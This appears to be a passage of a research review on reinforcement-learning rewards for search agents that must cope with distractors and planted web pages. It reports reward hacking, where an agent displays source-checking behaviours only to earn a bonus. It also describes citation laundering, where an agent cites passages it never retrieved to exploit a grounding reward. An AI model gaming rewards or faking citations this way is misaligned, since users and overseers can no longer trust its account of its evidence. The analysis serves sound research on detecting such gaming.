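*Lost in the Noise* prints the average in the first row as 55.5 instead of 44.6, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores behind it is about 44.6.

Fine-tuning cut the overall average by between 32% and 41% of its starting value. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples erases abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning avoided this, and the rationale-aware reward raised the overall average further with every kind of distractor.

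Much of that further gain has little to do with reading documents. With random documents, the added reward raised the overall average by 6.5 points, mostly because the score on BBEH-Mini, a set of logic problems, rose from 15.9% to 33.4%. If that score had stayed at 15.9%, the average would have been about 39.4.

On the retrieval sets, the gains were small and mixed. The outcome reward alone made Qwen3-4B worse with random documents and random chats, and the added reward did little more than reverse that decline. With hard negatives, the added reward raised the model's retrieval average by 2.3 points but lowered its MuSiQue score from 22.4% to 20.5%. The untrained model had scored 70.0% on MuSiQue without distractors, so most of the loss caused by distractors remained. With hard negatives, the added reward also raised the retrieval average for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 51.4% to 53.2%, but lowered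 it for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 36.1% to 32.7%.

The reward also doesn't give the model practice in choosing between a true passage and a false one. The filter on the hints excludes any text that contains the correct answer, so a sentence giving 1887 couldn't serve as a hint. A model trained this way learns to find background that helps it work out an answer. It could learn to choose between conflicting statements from the same training only if the data contained them, with the true one marked.

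Lee and colleagues also sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, the models wrote more reasoning and got fewer questions right. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning wasn't just a response to more text. The researchers describe the pattern as more computation giving worse results. But similar distractors could cause both the errors and the extra reasoning, since a model needs some extra reasoning to check a page that resembles the answer. If so, cutting the reasoning short wouldn't restore the lost accuracy.

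### A bonus for weighing authority

The most direct attempt to reward source assessment comes from Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*. They collected 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, got wrong. Language models compared the two trajectories for each question and listed what the successful one did better. After merging, four behaviours remained:

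- verifying information across several sources
- evaluating the authority of sources
- adapting the search to what earlier searches found
- recovering from errors

A language model then judged whether a trajectory showed each behaviour at any step. Its instructions define authority evaluation as noticing and trying to resolve conflicts between sources, and as giving more weight to official documents, academic papers and reputable news than to forums and blogs. This weighting is based on presumed credibility, meaning credibility judged by the type of source, so an agent that trusts a false page because it looks official would count as showing the behaviour.

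After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on an outcome reward alone, the share of trajectories that evaluated a source's authority fell from 18.1% to 9.8%, and the share that recovered from an error fell from 39.7% to 11.2%. Verification fell only slightly, from 28.3% to 25.2%. These declines are roughly what the earlier reward calculation would predict for a mostly accurate set of documents. They don't show that the model became worse at judging sources, since it can weigh a source without writing about it.

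Jin and colleagues then added 0.1 to the reward for each of the four behaviours that a trajectory showed. Authority evaluation rose to 50.8% and error recovery to 86.5%, but the agent scored 7.8% on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, compared with 16.3% for the outcome reward alone. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model imitates the behaviours without using them to solve the problem.

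The size of the drop in accuracy on GAIA is uncertain. The set has only 103 questions, and the main results list outcome-only training at 11.7%, not 16.3%. Compared with that lower figure, the agent trained with the bonus answered about four fewer questions correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, it did slightly better than the outcome-only agent, at 4.4% against 3.9%.

GRPO may have given the bonus more influence than its size suggests, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel that size, as with the penalty for wrong answers. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, and four show all four behaviours while the others show none, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had been right and four wrong. A model that fails most questions would produce many such groups, and from those it would learn only to display the behaviours.

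### Imitating the behaviours first

Jin and colleagues had more success with a method they call Behavior Priming. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten trajectories for each training question, and the researchers kept those that showed all four behaviours. The small model first learned to imitate these trajectories and then trained on the outcome reward alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, the averages over three web-research benchmarks were:

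| Trajectories imitated in the first stage | After imitation | After the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random sample | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Right answers | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviours, right answers only | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | 9.3 | 23.5 |

The most surprising result is in the last two rows, where trajectories that ended in wrong answers prepared the model about as well as those that ended in right ones. The first stage evidently taught the model a way of searching, and the outcome reward then taught it to use it to find answers. That fits EchoSpec's results, where a reward had little effect until the agent had learned by imitation to search past the planted pages.

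Small differences in this table may be noise. The mixed set of trajectories scored 22.3, lower than the sets with only right or only wrong answers, and there is no obvious reason for a mixture to do worse than both of its parts. The gap between 20.0 and 22.3 is not much larger than this unexplained difference.

The experiment gives little evidence about the effect of authority evaluation by itself, because the researchers tested only verification on its own. With 10,000 training steps, imitating trajectories chosen for verification led to a final average of 17.4, compared with 19.7 for trajectories showing all four behaviours. Authority evaluation might account for some or none of that difference. It also appeared in the comparison sets, in 42.2% of the random trajectories and 52.2% of the trajectories with right answers.

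Trajectory length is another possible explanation. Trajectories with all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, and those that ended in wrong answers averaged 7.6, against 3.9 for trajectories chosen for right answers. After the first stage, the model took more steps and more often found a right answer at least once in eight attempts, which gives GRPO more successes to reinforce. Persistence alone could produce both effects.

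The wrong-answer trajectories also limit what the model can have learned about sources. Some may contain a comparison of two pages' authority that favours the worse page, and the filter would have kept them. Training on these teaches a model to consider authority, but not to judge it well. One published example suggests that a model can appear to evaluate authority without doing so. The question is about enrolment in a clinical trial on acne, but the sentence marked as authority evaluation is about finding US Geological Survey pages on aquatic species. That may be an editing slip. If the model did write it, it copied a phrase from another task.

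### Searches that make the answer likelier

A process reward can avoid judging what the agent writes and measure the documents it finds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, score a search by how much its passages raise the probability of the reference answer. After each search, a frozen copy of the model reads only the question and the set of documents D found so far. The score for D is the average log-probability of the answer's L tokens:

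Φ(D) = (1/L) × Σ log p(answer token | question, D, earlier answer tokens)

The agent's own reasoning is left out, so it can't raise the score by hinting at an answer. In the better of the two versions tested, search k receives credit for all the progress from that point to the end of the three-search limit:

credit for search k = [Φ(final documents) − Φ(documents before search k)] / 6

Suppose the average log-probability of "1887" is −3 before any search. With invented values for the later steps, the agent that eventually reads Hearst's biography gets:

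| Search | What it finds | Φ afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted pages and the article on Flannery | −4 | (−1 + 3)/6 = +0.33 |
| 2 | Hearst's biography | −1 | (−1 + 4)/6 = +0.50 |
| 3 | Nothing new | −1 | 0 |

The first search made the right answer less likely, but it still earns credit because it led to the biography. If an agent finds only planted pages, which lowers Φ to −5, and then stops, its search gets (−5 + 3)/6 = −0.33. The method compares each credit with those of other attempts at the same question, scales it down and adds it to the advantage of the search query and the reasoning just before the query. A search that finds no new document can't earn a positive amount.

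This restored a signal that GRPO had lost. During training of Qwen2.5-3B, all eight attempts failed in 3,285 of the 8,192 groups, and the method produced some credit in 97.8% of those. On the usual seven question sets, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 38.2% with the 3B model and from 37.8% to 42.6% with the 7B model. The 7B model's larger gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since it reached 40.6% with RLOO, a similar algorithm, without a process reward.

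Getting a signal from failed groups does not guarantee higher accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of the credit to the words of the query but not to the reasoning before it, nearly every failed group still produced a signal, but accuracy fell to 35.3%, below that of ordinary GRPO. With the full method, the 3B agent sent a duplicate query on 24.8% of questions, compared with 42.4% under the outcome reward.

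A planted page would count against the search that found it because it makes 1887 less probable. The method could therefore encourage an agent to search past such pages, even in groups where every attempt ends in 1890. But the search credit doesn't depend on the final answer, so an agent that holds both the biography and the planted page earns the same credit whether it picks 1887 or 1890, and only exact match separates the two. The score also doesn't measure how well a true statement is supported, so a bare claim of 1887 might raise Φ as much as a well-referenced biography. The researchers used an ordinary copy of Wikipedia, so the method's effect on how agents handle planted pages remains a prediction.

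Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, provide some evidence that rewarding searches improves an agent's searching more than its reading. They built 14,000 questions with marked supporting passages and trained Qwen3-4B with credit for each search that found one. Average F1 on seven question sets rose to 54.3, from 51.3 with training on answers alone. Crediting any passage that contained the answer's words raised it to 53.5, even though unrelated passages can contain those words. On separate test questions, the agent trained with marked passages found 32.0% of the evidence on average, up from 27.5%. Among attempts that found the same share of the evidence, however, it was not consistently more accurate than the agent trained on answers alone.

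### Trying to refute a candidate answer

An agent can also test an answer by looking for evidence against it. In *FALCA*, by Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), one copy of a model, the Searcher, gathers evidence and proposes candidate answers. Other copies, called Falsifiers, each search for reasons to reject one candidate. A Falsifier reports that the candidate should be rejected, survives or remains uncertain, and the Searcher continues with that report in its context.

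The Searcher, based on Qwen3.5-4B, first imitates successful trajectories of this kind. Reinforcement learning then combines three rewards: one for a correct final answer, one for reaching intermediate facts, and one for each turn. A 35-billion-parameter judge model gives each turn a score s of −1 (harmful), 0 (neutral), 1 (useful) or 2 (critical), and the turn's reward is (s + 1)/3. The judge gives credit for refuting an unsupported candidate, obtaining reliable evidence or resolving a conflict.

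The averages over five search benchmarks were:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no Falsifier | 51.8 |
| Untrained, with Falsifier | 55.5 |
| FALCA | 64.7 |
| FALCA without the Falsifier | 52.8 |
| FALCA with imitation only | 60.5 |
| FALCA without rewards for intermediate facts and turns | 60.1 |

Reinforcement learning with only the final-answer reward did no better than imitation, so the process rewards seem to account for roughly the last four points. The ablation also removed the reward for intermediate facts, so that gain can't be attributed entirely to refutation. Removing the Falsifier itself had a larger effect, a drop of 11.9 points.

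In the published examples, the Falsifier mostly checks whether a candidate fits the question. One question is about a sportsperson born before India's independence who won a gold medal in a capital city. The Searcher proposed Joseph G Abraham. The Falsifier found that he was born after independence and won his medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital, and the Searcher then found the right answer, Tulsidas Balaram. The Falsifier did not have to doubt a source to reject the first candidate. This kind of check helps with accurate pages that answer a slightly different question, like the one about academic staff in Hong Kong.

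The method could still detect the planted page about Hearst. A Falsifier given the candidate 1890 would search for contrary evidence and might find the biography. It is instructed to open authoritative pages before rejecting a candidate, and to keep one only if it has direct support. But it searches the same index as the Searcher, so if eight planted pages fill the top results, they provide that support and the Falsifier keeps 1890. The Falsifier could also wrongly reject 1887, because a planted page appears to contradict it. To score that turn correctly, the judge would have to identify which page was reliable. Dou and colleagues didn't test planted pages.

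### Citations of passages the agent never retrieved

A program can check some process rewards exactly, without a judge or an answer key. For example, a proof-of-retrieval reward checks whether the agent cited a passage that a search had actually returned to it. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited rewards of this kind before using them for training. They corrupted one detail in each of a search agent's saved attempts and calculated the reward before and after. The reward had a loophole if the corrupted attempt scored at least as high as the original.

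Their base reward combined the quality of the answer and its grounding in evidence with a deduction for searches and several penalties for cheating. On 593 questions, it always penalised attempts whose searches the researchers had deleted and attempts with invented citations. It was weaker against what they call citation laundering, which replaces a cited passage with a real one that the agent never retrieved. When a simple word-matching program proposed the replacements, its first choice succeeded on 4.3% of questions and the best of up to eight on 6.7%.

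An extra penalty of 1.2 for citing an unretrieved passage removed every success. A broader set of penalties worked less well, with 3.4% of the attacks still succeeding. One example shows why:

| Effect of the laundered citation on the reward | Base reward | One extra penalty | Broader set of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the base reward | +0.81 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| Penalty for an unretrieved passage | – | −1.20 | −1.20 |
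| Removal of a penalty on the original citation | – | – | +0.80 |
| Total | +0.81 | −0.39 | +0.41 |

The broader set of checks also penalised citations that the benchmark hadn't marked as supporting evidence. The original attempt incurred this penalty, and laundering the citation removed it, which offset most of the new penalty. Adding checks to a reward can therefore reopen a loophole that a single check had closed.

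Liu and colleagues then trained two agents that differed only in the extra penalty. The penalised agent's citations were 2.0 points more precise, and the share of marked evidence it cited was 1.5 points higher. It is doubtful that the penalty caused these gains. The violation did not become rarer, and only 18 of the agent's 58,368 training attempts contained it. Those 18 fell in seven GRPO groups. Normalisation cancelled the penalty in two of them, as happens when every attempt in a group contains the same violation, so the penalty changed the update in only five groups. With one training run for each reward, ordinary variation between runs could explain the improvement.

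The planted page about Hearst would pass this check, because an agent that retrieves the page, cites it and answers 1890 has cited a passage it read. Liu and colleagues note that the check doesn't establish that a cited passage supports the answer, and that planted documents would need separate tests.
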